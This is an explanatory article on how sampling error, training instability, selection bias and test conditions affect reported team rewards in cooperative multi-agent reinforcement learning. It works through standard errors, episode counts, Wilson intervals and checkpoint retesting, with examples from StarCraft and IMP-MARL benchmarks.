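# Evaluation noise in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: how test episodes and checkpoint timing change reported team rewards

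## What a reported team reward measures

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, each choosing its own actions, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents may be robots in a simulated warehouse or soldiers in a computer game. Researchers judge a learning method by how much reward the team collects or how often it wins. They usually measure this in short tests throughout training and in a longer test afterwards, and the two results often differ.

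In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a team of five game units for two million time steps. Every 10,000 steps, the software pauses training, plays 32 test games and records the team's win rate. The learning curve, which plots these win rates against training steps, peaks at about 90% (29 wins in 32 games) roughly two thirds of the way through. After training, the researcher plays 320 games with the final version of the team, which wins 224 of them, or 70%.

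Both figures are correct counts, and they could differ for four reasons. Sampling error is the gap between a team's score over a limited number of games and the score it would get in the long run, and 32 games are few. Instability is real change in the team as it keeps learning, so it may have been better at the peak than at the end. Selection bias arises because the peak is the highest of some 200 noisy scores and is therefore likely to be a lucky one. Test conditions may also have differed, for example if the agents acted partly at random in one test but not in the other. Several of these can affect the same run, and telling them apart requires knowing exactly what each number estimates.

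### The joint policy and its true value

The standard model of the cooperative setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) describes in full in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has a state, such as the position and health of every unit on a battlefield. At each time step, every agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and all the agents' actions, and produces a single reward that the agents share. Each agent also receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of the state. An episode is one play from a starting state to an end, such as a win, a defeat or a time limit.

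An agent's policy is a rule that maps what the agent has seen and done so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies. Since the agents act separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the history of agent $i$ and $a_i$ its action. For evaluation the joint policy is a single object. There is only one reward, so a test scores the whole team, and a change in one agent's rule makes a new joint policy with a value of its own.

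What the agents learn to maximise is an expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. Written out term by term, the objective that Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, give is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the randomness in the environment and any random choices the agents make. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

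The team return is the sum of the shared reward over one episode, and test scores normally leave out the discount. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds up the rewards of each test episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37% of its full value in the learning objective but for all of it in the test score. A policy can therefore improve on the discounted return it is trained to maximise while its reported return falls, even without noise.

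The true value of a policy is the average team return that a fixed joint policy would get over infinitely many episodes. Nobody observes it directly. In principle one could calculate it from the probabilities of every state and observation, but in practice, as Amato notes, learning algorithms approximate such averages by sampling, and so do evaluators. They play $N$ episodes and report

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

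where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. A reported team reward is thus an estimate of the true value of one particular joint policy under one particular set of test conditions.

How the agents choose their actions is part of those conditions. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), each agent explores during training by taking a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and then stays there. The agents draw independently, so at a probability of 0.05, at least one agent is choosing at random on about 23% of steps in a team of five and about 75% in a team of 27. During tests, every agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The exploring team and the tested team therefore follow different joint policies with different true values, even though they share the same networks.

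### From a seed to a learning curve

A training run is one complete training of an algorithm from one random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. The seed fixes the initial network weights, the exploratory actions and any randomness the environment draws from the same generator, so repeating a seed should repeat the run, within limits. On *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for agents whose interests partly conflict, using the same seed, settings and type of hardware reproduces a recorded test trajectory to within a relative error of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The developers set a looser standard for a retrained algorithm, whose learning curve should fall within one standard error (the typical error of an average) of the released curve.

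Training with a different seed often produces a visibly different curve, so researchers train several runs. Samvelyan and colleagues used five runs for each experiment, each taking 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card, and Cardei and colleagues also used five. A published learning curve therefore usually summarizes several runs. Samvelyan and colleagues plot the median across runs, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile, whereas the curve in the invented case shows a single run.

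An in-training evaluation is a short test of the current policy, with learning off, repeated at fixed intervals during a run. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps and play 32 episodes, with each agent acting only on its own observations. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* and found that this interval and number of episodes were the most common, along with a training length of two million steps. A run with these settings produces about 200 scores from about 6,400 test games.

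Other researchers test less often but play more episodes each time. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, evaluate 41 times per run with 100 episodes each time, and Papadopoulos and colleagues play 100 episodes every 50,000 steps. Each point on their curves is based on about three times as many episodes.

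A checkpoint is the joint policy saved at one moment of a run. Learning curves often include points that have no checkpoint. In the settings for *HLSMAC* (2025), a StarCraft benchmark for high-level strategy, the software tests the policy every 10,000 steps but saves it only every 2,000,000, or once for every 200 tests. With those settings, the researcher in the invented case would have no copy of the team that scored 90% and could not run it again.

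The final evaluation is a longer test of one chosen checkpoint after training. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 320 episodes, ten times the in-training number, played with the best joint policy found during training. In the StarCraft experiments of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Yu, Velu and colleagues instead score each seed by the median of its last ten in-training win rates, each over 32 games. A column of final results may therefore describe a single policy in one paper and ten successive policies in another.

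### The algorithms

Eight algorithms recur in this literature. Most use centralised training for decentralised execution, in which training may draw on information from the whole team, or even the full state, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own history.

Four of the eight are value-based. They learn Q-values, which estimate the future return from taking a given action, and each agent picks the action with the highest value.

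- Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent its own Q-values and treats the teammates as part of the environment.
- VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the agents' Q-values together and trains the sum to predict the team's return.
- QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. The best joint action is then still the combination of each agent's own best action.
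- QPLEX keeps that agreement between individual and joint choices but can represent, in principle, every team value function that satisfies it.

The other four adjust the policies directly. They use a critic, a second network that estimates values during training and plays no part afterwards.

- IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) limits how far a policy can move in one update and gives each agent a critic that sees only local information. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that it matched or beat leading joint-learning methods there.
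- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) is the same method with a critic that also sees global information.
- COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares the action an agent took with the average over its alternatives, holding the teammates' actions fixed, to estimate what that agent contributed.
- FACMAC, which Peng and Rashid (2020), in *FACMAC*, introduced with their co-authors, builds a central critic out of per-agent parts, much as QMIX does, and improves all the agents' actions together.

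The obvious test policy for a value-based agent is to take its highest-valued action. IPPO, MAPPO and COMA learn probabilities, so the evaluator has to decide whether agents should sample from them or always take the likeliest action. Cardei and colleagues apply a deterministic rule to every method. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns off learning for the last 5,000 steps but keeps a fixed exploration temperature, which sets how random the agents' choices are. Both approaches are defensible, but their scores measure different policies.

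### The test environments and their scores

Four families of environments supply most of the results.

| Environment | What the team does | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's scripted AI | Win rate, sometimes return |
| Multi-agent particle environments | Agents move on a plane, for example to cover a set of landmarks without colliding | Return |
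| Level-Based Foraging | Agents on a grid collect food, some of which needs several agents at once | Return |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | Robots fetch requested shelves and earn reward only for completed deliveries | Return |

In SMAC, Samvelyan and colleagues train the agents on a shaped reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, plus a bonus for victory, but they score the team on the share of battles it wins. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. A team can therefore collect a good deal of reward in battles it loses, and its return can rise while its win rate stays the same. Papoudakis and colleagues report returns for SMAC, so their figures are not directly comparable with win rates for the same maps.

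A win rate is also an average over episodes, equal to the average return when the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Its true value is the probability that the team wins. Under SMAC's optional sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the win rate converts exactly to an average undiscounted return, so 90% corresponds to 0.8 and 70% to 0.4. No such formula connects the default shaped return to the win rate. Gorsane and colleagues ask researchers to report both the return and the environment's own measure, which seems right.

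Returns also have no common scale across tasks. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the best average return on each task lay between 0.08 and 0.98 in foraging and between about 7 and 28 in the warehouse. On Spread, the particle task with landmarks, the best averages were about −767 with four agents and −5,926 with eight. A drop of 0.2 between the learning curve and the final evaluation would be a serious discrepancy in foraging but negligible in Spread.

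Even a perfect estimate of the true value would not show how the team earned its reward. Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of learning methods on a task in which agents divide up jobs spread over a map. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as much time as the other to agents standing idle after choosing a job that a teammate also wanted. Returns were also close in Level-Based Foraging with two agents and full observability, at 0.984 for MAPPO and 0.994 for independent Q-learning, but the Q-learning team made 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up food.

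## Deciding how many test episodes to run

Playing more test episodes reduces sampling error, but not instability, selection bias or the effect of a change in test conditions. To see how fast sampling error shrinks, a researcher can test a single checkpoint with learning off and the same action rule in every game. In the invented example, the final version of the team won 224 of 320 games, or 70%, under these conditions. How far the team's true win rate might be from 70% depends on how much the results of single games vary and how many games the researcher played.

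### The standard error of a score

Write $R_1, \dots, R_n$ for the returns of $n$ independent episodes, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single return, roughly the typical distance between one episode's return and the true value. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of $n$ returns has variance $n\sigma^2$. The average is that sum divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

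$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error, SE, is the typical size of the sampling error. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, so evaluators substitute the standard deviation of the returns they observed:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar R)^2}$$

When the number of test episodes $n$ is large, the average return is nearly normally distributed, even if single returns are not. About 95% of tests then give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, a distance called the 95% margin. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

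For a win rate, each episode counts as 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of such a score is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The evaluator needs no separate estimate of the spread, because the win rate fixes it. The spread is widest at 50%.

| Test episodes | 95% margin at a true win rate of 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|
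| 32 | ±17.3 points | ±10.4 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 320 | ±5.5 | ±3.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

With the usual 32 test episodes, a team with a true win rate of 50% wins 11 to 21 games in about 95% of tests. Even if the team had stopped changing, its learning curve would mostly vary between about 34% and 66%.

Published results illustrate both formulas. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) tests a program on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own and the team can score up to 25. The team scored 25 in 77.53% of 10,000 two-player games, with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, which matches the win-rate formula. The average score was 24.654, with a standard error of 0.007. Multiplying that standard error by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ gives the standard deviation of a single game's score,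 about 0.7 points.

Even 1,000 test episodes can be too few to rank methods that perform similarly. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) played 1,000 StarCraft battles with each of several methods for coping with lost messages between agents. On one map with eight agents, three of the methods won 75.8%, 76.0% and 76.3% of their battles. Each win rate had a margin of error of nearly three points, much larger than the differences between them.

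### From a wanted margin to a number of episodes

Turning the formula round gives the number of episodes for a margin of $m$:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

A short pilot test can provide an estimate of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of episode returns. Suppose a warehouse team plays 50 pilot episodes, with an average return of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 6.0, and the evaluator wants to estimate the true mean return to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. Then $n = (1.96 \times 6.0 / 0.5)^2$, or 554 episodes. But the pilot's estimate of $\sigma$ is uncertain. If returns are roughly normal, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.0 to 7.5, so the required number of episodes could be anywhere from about 390 to 860. It is sensible to plan for the upper part of that range.

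For a win rate, the same formula becomes $n = 1.96^2\,p(1-p)/m^2$. Suppose a pilot of 32 games yields 22 wins, or 69%, and the evaluator wants a margin of three points. The pilot's win rate gives 918 games. But the pilot is compatible with true win rates from about 51% to 82%, and the worst case of 50% calls for 1,068 games. Running the larger number takes only 150 more games and protects against the pilot's error.

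The evaluator should fix the number of episodes before looking at the scores, because stopping as soon as the average looks good biases it upwards. Sequential tests allow early stopping by design and can save many episodes, but the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a test that stops early needs a different kind of interval from the fixed-sample one above.

An evaluator with a large pool of recorded episodes can skip the formula and measure the error directly. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) describes this for a robot-control system with 50 episodes on each of 54 task variants. Drawing six episodes per variant at random, 10,000 times, gave an average score of 34.59, with the middle 95% of draws between 30.65 and 38.51. The first six episodes on record gave 36.55. So a test of 324 episodes could easily be off by three or four points. The method understates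 the error of large samples, because a draw of all 50 episodes always reproduces the pool exactly, however unrepresentative the pool is.

Comparing two checkpoints takes more test episodes than estimating each one's performance to within a tolerable margin. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy. The 320 episodes that Gorsane and colleagues recommend for a final evaluation fall slightly short of this, so a ten-point gap is about the smallest their protocol can reliably detect between two fixed teams.

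Testing both checkpoints on the same episodes can reduce the number needed, because both teams then face the same hard starts and that part of the luck cancels out of the difference between their scores. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) used this method in a single-agent task, choosing video quality over a changing network. It had to detect improvements of 0.01, but one policy's average score over 8,192 episodes varied by 0.026 between random seeds. If that figure is a standard deviation, estimating a single score with a margin of error of 0.01 would take more than 200,000 episodes. Replaying identical episodes with identical noise for the old and new policies removed most of the variation from the comparison. Pairing episodes this way probably helps less in StarCraft, where two teams' battles soon diverge even if they start from the same position.

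The number of test episodes needed depends as much on how close the policies are in performance as on how noisy the game is. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) took every policy from 30 training runs on each of seven single-agent control tasks and ranked the policies within each run by their scores over 500 episodes. It then checked how well smaller, independent tests reproduced those rankings. With five episodes, the average rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.978 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only 0.835 on a lunar-landing task. Getting the correlation reliably above 0.95 took five episodes on Hopper and 250 on the lunar lander, so an episode count borrowed from another environment is a very poor guide. These correlations also overstate how well a short test separates two good checkpoints, because they cover whole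 training runs, including early policies that are easy to tell from late ones.

### Why team returns are harder to average than they look

Because the agents share one reward, a bigger team gives the evaluator no more data per episode and can make the results noisier. For example, if each agent independently blunders in 1% of episodes and any blunder loses the game, a team of five loses about 5% of its games this way and a team of 27 loses about 24%.

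Rare joint failures can greatly increase the number of test episodes needed if each one loses most of the score. In Hanabi, for example, the team starts with three lives and loses one for each wrongly played card. Under the standard rules, described in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), losing all three ends the game with a score of 0, however many cards the team had already placed. If a team averages 24 in 98% of games, with a standard deviation of 1, and loses all three lives in the other 2%, these losses lower its true mean only slightly, to 23.52, but raise the standard deviation from 1 to 3.5. The evaluator then needs 1,179 games instead of 97 for a margin of 0.2.

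A short test of this team is also likely to miss the problem, because 32 games have a 52% chance of containing no strike-out. When that happens, the average is near 24, the standard deviation is near 1 and the margin of error is only ±0.35. The resulting interval usually excludes the true value. No calculation on those 32 returns can correct this. Bootstrapping, for example, estimates the error by drawing repeatedly from the observed episodes, so it cannot draw a failure that the sample lacks.

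The scoring rule can change how many test games are needed. For games between AI players, *The Convention Gap* (2026) records both a strict Hanabi score, which falls to zero after a strike-out, and a partial score, which keeps the cards already played. If the imagined team had typically placed 15 cards before striking out, partial scoring would cut the required number of games from 1,179 to 247. The two averages estimate different true values, so evaluators should choose between them based on what they want to know, not on how many games they would save.

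Evaluators who mainly worry about failures may do better to search for them than to test on random episodes. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods that search for episodes in which a team does badly, defining failure as roughly the worst 5% of episodes. A good search method finds a higher share of failures than random testing and, by design, a lower average reward. That average can't be used to estimate the team's expected reward, which requires episodes sampled as the environment normally generates them.

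Returns can also fall into two clusters with little in between. The classic demonstration is a single-agent study, *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019), which measured how much one trained agent's score varies from game to game, rather than how much results vary between training runs. Clary and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the scores of one algorithm's agents covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, another algorithm's agents averaged 2,425, with a standard error of 54, but their scores formed two clusters, and the average was among their least common scores.

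Clary and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the whole distribution of scores, and that even a mean with its standard error is inappropriate when the scores form two clusters. Reporting the distribution is good advice and easy to follow, since it only takes more games with an already trained agent. Rejecting the mean and standard error goes too far here, because the true value is an average by definition, and with enough episodes the standard error correctly describes the uncertainty about it, whatever the shape of the distribution. When scores form two clusters, though, the average doesn't describe a typical game, and small samples are unreliable because a few extra games from one cluster shift the average a lot.

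*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that single evaluations on Hopper still split into two clusters for every variant tested. It handles this by averaging a run's last five evaluations, which steadies the curve, but the average no longer describes one fixed checkpoint.

Random starting positions add another source of variation, so the error depends on the number of different starts as well as the number of episodes. Suppose the average return from a given start varies between starts with a standard deviation of 3, and returns from the same start vary with a standard deviation of 4. One return from a new random start then has a standard deviation of 5, and 1,000 new starts give a standard error of 0.16. If the evaluator instead plays 100 episodes from each of ten starts, the variance of the average is $3^2/10 + 4^2/1000$, and the standard error is 0.96,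 six times as large for the same number of episodes. Reusing random seeds has the same effect, which is why Hu and colleagues gave all 1,000 test episodes distinct seeds that they had not used in training.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that draws a new environment configuration for each episode and reports separate win rates for configurations the team saw in training and for new ones. This split is informative, but each win rate uses only some of the episodes, so the evaluator has to choose an $n$ large enough for the smaller group.

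### Win rates near 0% and 100%

The usual margin of error is unreliable for win rates near 0% or 100%. A team that wins all 32 test games has an estimated $p$ of 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team could never lose. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, gives a margin of about ±19 points for ten trials near a 90% success rate, which puts the top of the interval at 109%.

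A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only with at least ten wins and ten losses. At a 90% win rate, 32 games produce about three losses.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by taking the standard error from the candidate true value instead of from the observed score. It contains every $p$ for which the observed win rate $\hat p$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors, that is, every $p$ satisfying $(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2 p(1-p)/n$. Solving the quadratic for its two end points gives

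$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Wins | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 29 of 32 | 81% to 101% | 76% to 97% |
| 32 of 32 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 224 of 320 | 65.0% to 75.0% | 64.8% to 74.8% |
| 8 of 1,000 | 0.2% to 1.4% | 0.4% to 1.6% |

In the middle of the range the two intervals agree, so an evaluator can use the Wilson interval for every win rate. Hu and colleagues do this for all the win rates they report, which range from 93.0% to 0%. The method at 0% won none of its 1,000 battles, and its interval runs from 0% to 0.4%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), on automated robot training, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. Five successes give an interval of 24% to 76%, and even ten successes give 72% to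 100%.

The 29 wins in 32 episodes in the table are the peak of the invented learning curve. The 76% to 97% interval does not account for selection bias, so it would be valid only if the researcher had chosen that checkpoint in advance.

A team that never fails in testing can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability $q$, its chance of playing $n$ games without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. *REIN* (2026) applies this bound to language models that never succeed in a set of attempts, and the arithmetic is the same for teams that never fail. For 32 games the limit is 8.9%. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the same confidence, a team has to play 299 games without a failure.

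### The IMP-MARL experiment

*IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023), a set of environments about maintaining infrastructure, contains the fullest check on test length in a cooperative benchmark. Each agent looks after one component of a system such as an offshore wind turbine, and decides every year whether to leave it alone, inspect it or repair it. The agents share a reward that is always negative, made up of penalties for inspections, repairs and the risk of failure. Returns are discounted with $\gamma = 0.95$.

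Leroy and colleagues compared seven learning methods, with ten seeds per setting and up to 100 agents. They trained for two million time steps, saved the networks every 20,000 steps, and ran 10,000 test episodes with each saved version. That is about 100 checkpoints and a million test episodes per run.

To justify the number, they took the checkpoints of a single FACMAC run on a 100-component wind farm and repeated all the tests with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 episodes per checkpoint. They describe 100 repetitions for each number of episodes in one passage and refer to ten test runs in another. For each number of episodes, they then looked for the largest difference between repeated tests of the same checkpoint.

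| Episodes per test | Largest difference between repeats | Best average return at that checkpoint | Difference as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 231.89 | −2,786.1 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.8 | −2,757.2 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 24.8 | −2,622.8 | 0.9% |

Leroy and colleagues describe the first row as a difference of up to 10%. The team did not change between repeats, so the whole difference is sampling error. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes should divide the error by ten, and the largest difference fell by a factor of 9.4. They also found that with 100 episodes the estimated standard deviation varied noticeably from test to test, so a small pilot may estimate it poorly.

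The noise is striking because the environment already removes an obvious source of it. Each year the reward deducts the probability of failure times the cost of failure, rather than the cost of a simulated collapse, so the remaining randomness comes mainly from what inspections find. An environment that simulated collapses would probably need even more test episodes.

Leroy and colleagues say that the experiment covers one set of networks out of 1,920 training runs and cannot support a final conclusion. Each figure in the table is also the gap between the highest and lowest test scores at the checkpoint where that gap was widest, so a typical 100-episode score would be off by much less than 8%. Whether 10,000 episodes were necessary depends on the size of the differences being compared. On the 100-agent wind farm without a shared charge for each maintenance campaign, the best policies from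 QMIX and QPLEX scored −1,224.1 and −1,213.2, which is less than 1% apart. If their returns are about as noisy as FACMAC's, a difference that small would be undetectable with 100 episodes and still doubtful with 10,000.

### What test episodes cost

Running $n$ test episodes with an average length of $L$ steps after every $K$ training steps adds $nL/K$ simulated steps per training step. For StarCraft battles of about 50 steps, 32 test games every 10,000 training steps add about 16% more simulated steps. With 1,000 games per test, testing would take five times as many steps as training.

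Leroy and colleagues spent longer on testing than on training in every experiment, even though testing ran ten environments in parallel and had more processors. Training usually took less than ten hours. Their wind-farm episodes last 20 steps, so two million training steps amount to 100,000 episodes, and they played ten times as many in tests.

Step counts somewhat overstate the share of computing time that tests take, because a training step also includes updating the networks. They also understate it, because good policies often take longer to test. In five of the seven tasks that Echevarrieta and colleagues studied, an episode can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over, so a policy that stays upright uses more steps per episode. Time set aside for tests based on the length of early episodes will therefore be too short. Echevarrieta and colleagues tried many combinations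 of test length and frequency, and outside the two simplest tasks, most of them took more than 20% of the learning time. They proposed fixing the share of computing time for tests at 20% and letting the interval between tests adjust.

Running only 32 test episodes is hard to justify with a fast simulator that runs on a graphics card. He and Liu evaluated 8,192 episodes of their video-streaming task in 0.53 seconds on such a simulator, against 220 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, 200 in-training evaluations of that size would take under two minutes instead of about 12 hours.

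Running test episodes in parallel can bias the results if testing stops after a fixed number of steps. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* runs its tests on 256 copies of the environment for 256 steps each, or 65,536 steps in total. Under such a limit, short episodes finish more often than long ones and can be over-represented among the completed games. If a team tends to lose quickly and win slowly, its measured win rate will be too low. Counting a fixed number of episodes from each copy, and letting them all finish, avoids this bias.

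When the simulator is slow, it is better to run a large number of test games at one checkpoint than at all of them. In the invented example, the 1,068 games that guarantee a three-point margin would take about 53,000 steps at 50 steps a game, less than 3% of the two million used for training.

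## Telling an unstable algorithm from a noisy evaluation

When a learning curve jumps between 50% and 90%, the team may really be getting better and worse, or it may hardly be changing and each test may have too few games. A researcher can usually tell which from the scores already on the curve, and can confirm it by testing saved checkpoints again. Playing a thousand games at one checkpoint gives a precise score for that checkpoint but no information about its neighbours.

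### Subtracting the sampling error

The score $X_k$ at checkpoint $k$ is the true value $V_k$ plus a sampling error. If each evaluation plays fresh episodes, the errors have nothing to do with the true values, and the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the instability. Nobody observes it directly, but the other two terms are easy to calculate, so it can be found by subtraction:

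1. Pick a stretch late in one training run where the curve has levelled off, such as the last 20 evaluations.
2. Compute the variance of those 20 scores.
3. Compute the variance that sampling error predicts. For a win rate this is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average win rate over the stretch. For returns, take the variance of the single-episode returns within each evaluation, divide by $n$, and average over the evaluations.
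4. Subtract the predicted variance from the observed one and take the square root.

Suppose the last 20 evaluations of the invented run average a 70% win rate, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 32 games per evaluation, sampling error alone predicts a standard deviation of 0.08. Because variances add, the team's true win rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15^2 - 0.08^2}$, or about 13 percentage points. Sampling error accounts for only 28% of the variance on the curve. Subtracting the standard deviations directly would give 0.07, which is too low.

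Twenty scores are enough to show that this team is unstable but not to measure its instability precisely. If its true win rate never changed, the standard deviation of 20 scores would exceed 0.10 only about 5% of the time, so the observed 0.15 is strong evidence that the win rate did change. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation left after removing evaluation noise runs from about 0.08 to 0.20, and with only five evaluations it would run from 0.04 to 0.42. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the checkpoints as independent draws.

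If a team's true win rate is constant, the observed variance falls below the predicted variance about half the time, which makes the remainder negative. A negative remainder means the test found no instability, but some may still exist. With 20 evaluations of 32 games each, the true win rate must vary with a standard deviation of at least about nine percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the instability. With 320 games per evaluation, a standard deviation of about three points is enough.

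The test overestimates instability if the team is still improving, because the upward trend inflates the observed variance. Using the changes between successive scores removes most of the trend, but each change contains the errors of two evaluations, so the amount to subtract becomes $2\sigma^2/n$. If the software replays the same random seeds at every evaluation, the scores share some of their error, and the subtraction removes too much. The test requires the raw scores of single runs, because smoothing curves or averaging them over several runs removes part of the variation. The researcher can average the variances across runs afterwards.

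### Testing saved checkpoints again

A researcher can check whether a drop in win rate is real by playing many new episodes with a few neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose two successive evaluations in the invented run gave 28 wins in 32 games (88%) and 17 in 32 (53%). The researcher plays 1,000 new games with each team, with learning off and the same action rule as before. At win rates near 70%, the 95% margin for the difference is about four points. New scores of 71% and 69% would show that the drop was mostly luck. New scores of 84% and 58% would show that the team got much worse within 10,000 training steps.

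The episodes have to be new because the researcher chose these two checkpoints for the large gap between their scores, and the original scores probably exaggerate that gap even if part of it is real. Testing five neighbouring checkpoints on 1,000 episodes each takes about 250,000 steps at 50 steps an episode, an eighth of the training length.

This check requires saved checkpoints, so the saving interval should match the testing interval for at least the last part of training. If nobody saved them, repeating the run with the same seed may recover them. Leroy and colleagues in effect ran this check on every checkpoint of every run by playing 10,000 episodes with each. In the run where they measured the noise, repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed by less than 1%, so a larger jump on that run's curve would be a real change in the team.

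A real change in performance can also be an improvement. In *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025), a version of QMIX without the usual restriction on its mixing network first settles on poor solutions in difficult StarCraft battles, then escapes them and improves rapidly. The subtraction test would count that improvement as instability, because variance increases whether rewards rise or fall.

### Dispersion and drawdown within a run

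Measuring falls separately from rises avoids this problem. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed three measures for a single learning curve.

- Dispersion across time is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the changes between successive evaluations, computed within a sliding window.
- Short-term risk is the average of the worst changes from one evaluation to the next, for example the worst 5%.
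- Long-term risk is the same average taken over drawdowns. The drawdown at any moment is the distance between the current score and the highest score so far.

If successive evaluations give win rates of 60, 72, 65, 70, 50 and 68%, the changes are +12, −7, +5, −20 and +18 points, and the middle half of them spans 19 points. The worst single change is −20 points. The largest drawdown is 22 points, from the peak of 72% to 50%. Drawdown also detects a slow decline made of many small losses, which the other two measures can miss.

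Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five algorithms on seven simulated-robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task. SAC and TD3, which both learn from stored past experience, had similar median returns, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a clearly higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. A ranking by average return can therefore hide large differences in stability.

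Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on them to assess how reward design affects training. In *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark of practical tasks such as chip layout and robot walking, PPO had half the short-term and long-term risk of SAC. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the tail-risk calculation to the size of learning updates, rather than to scores, across 21 multi-agent tasks.

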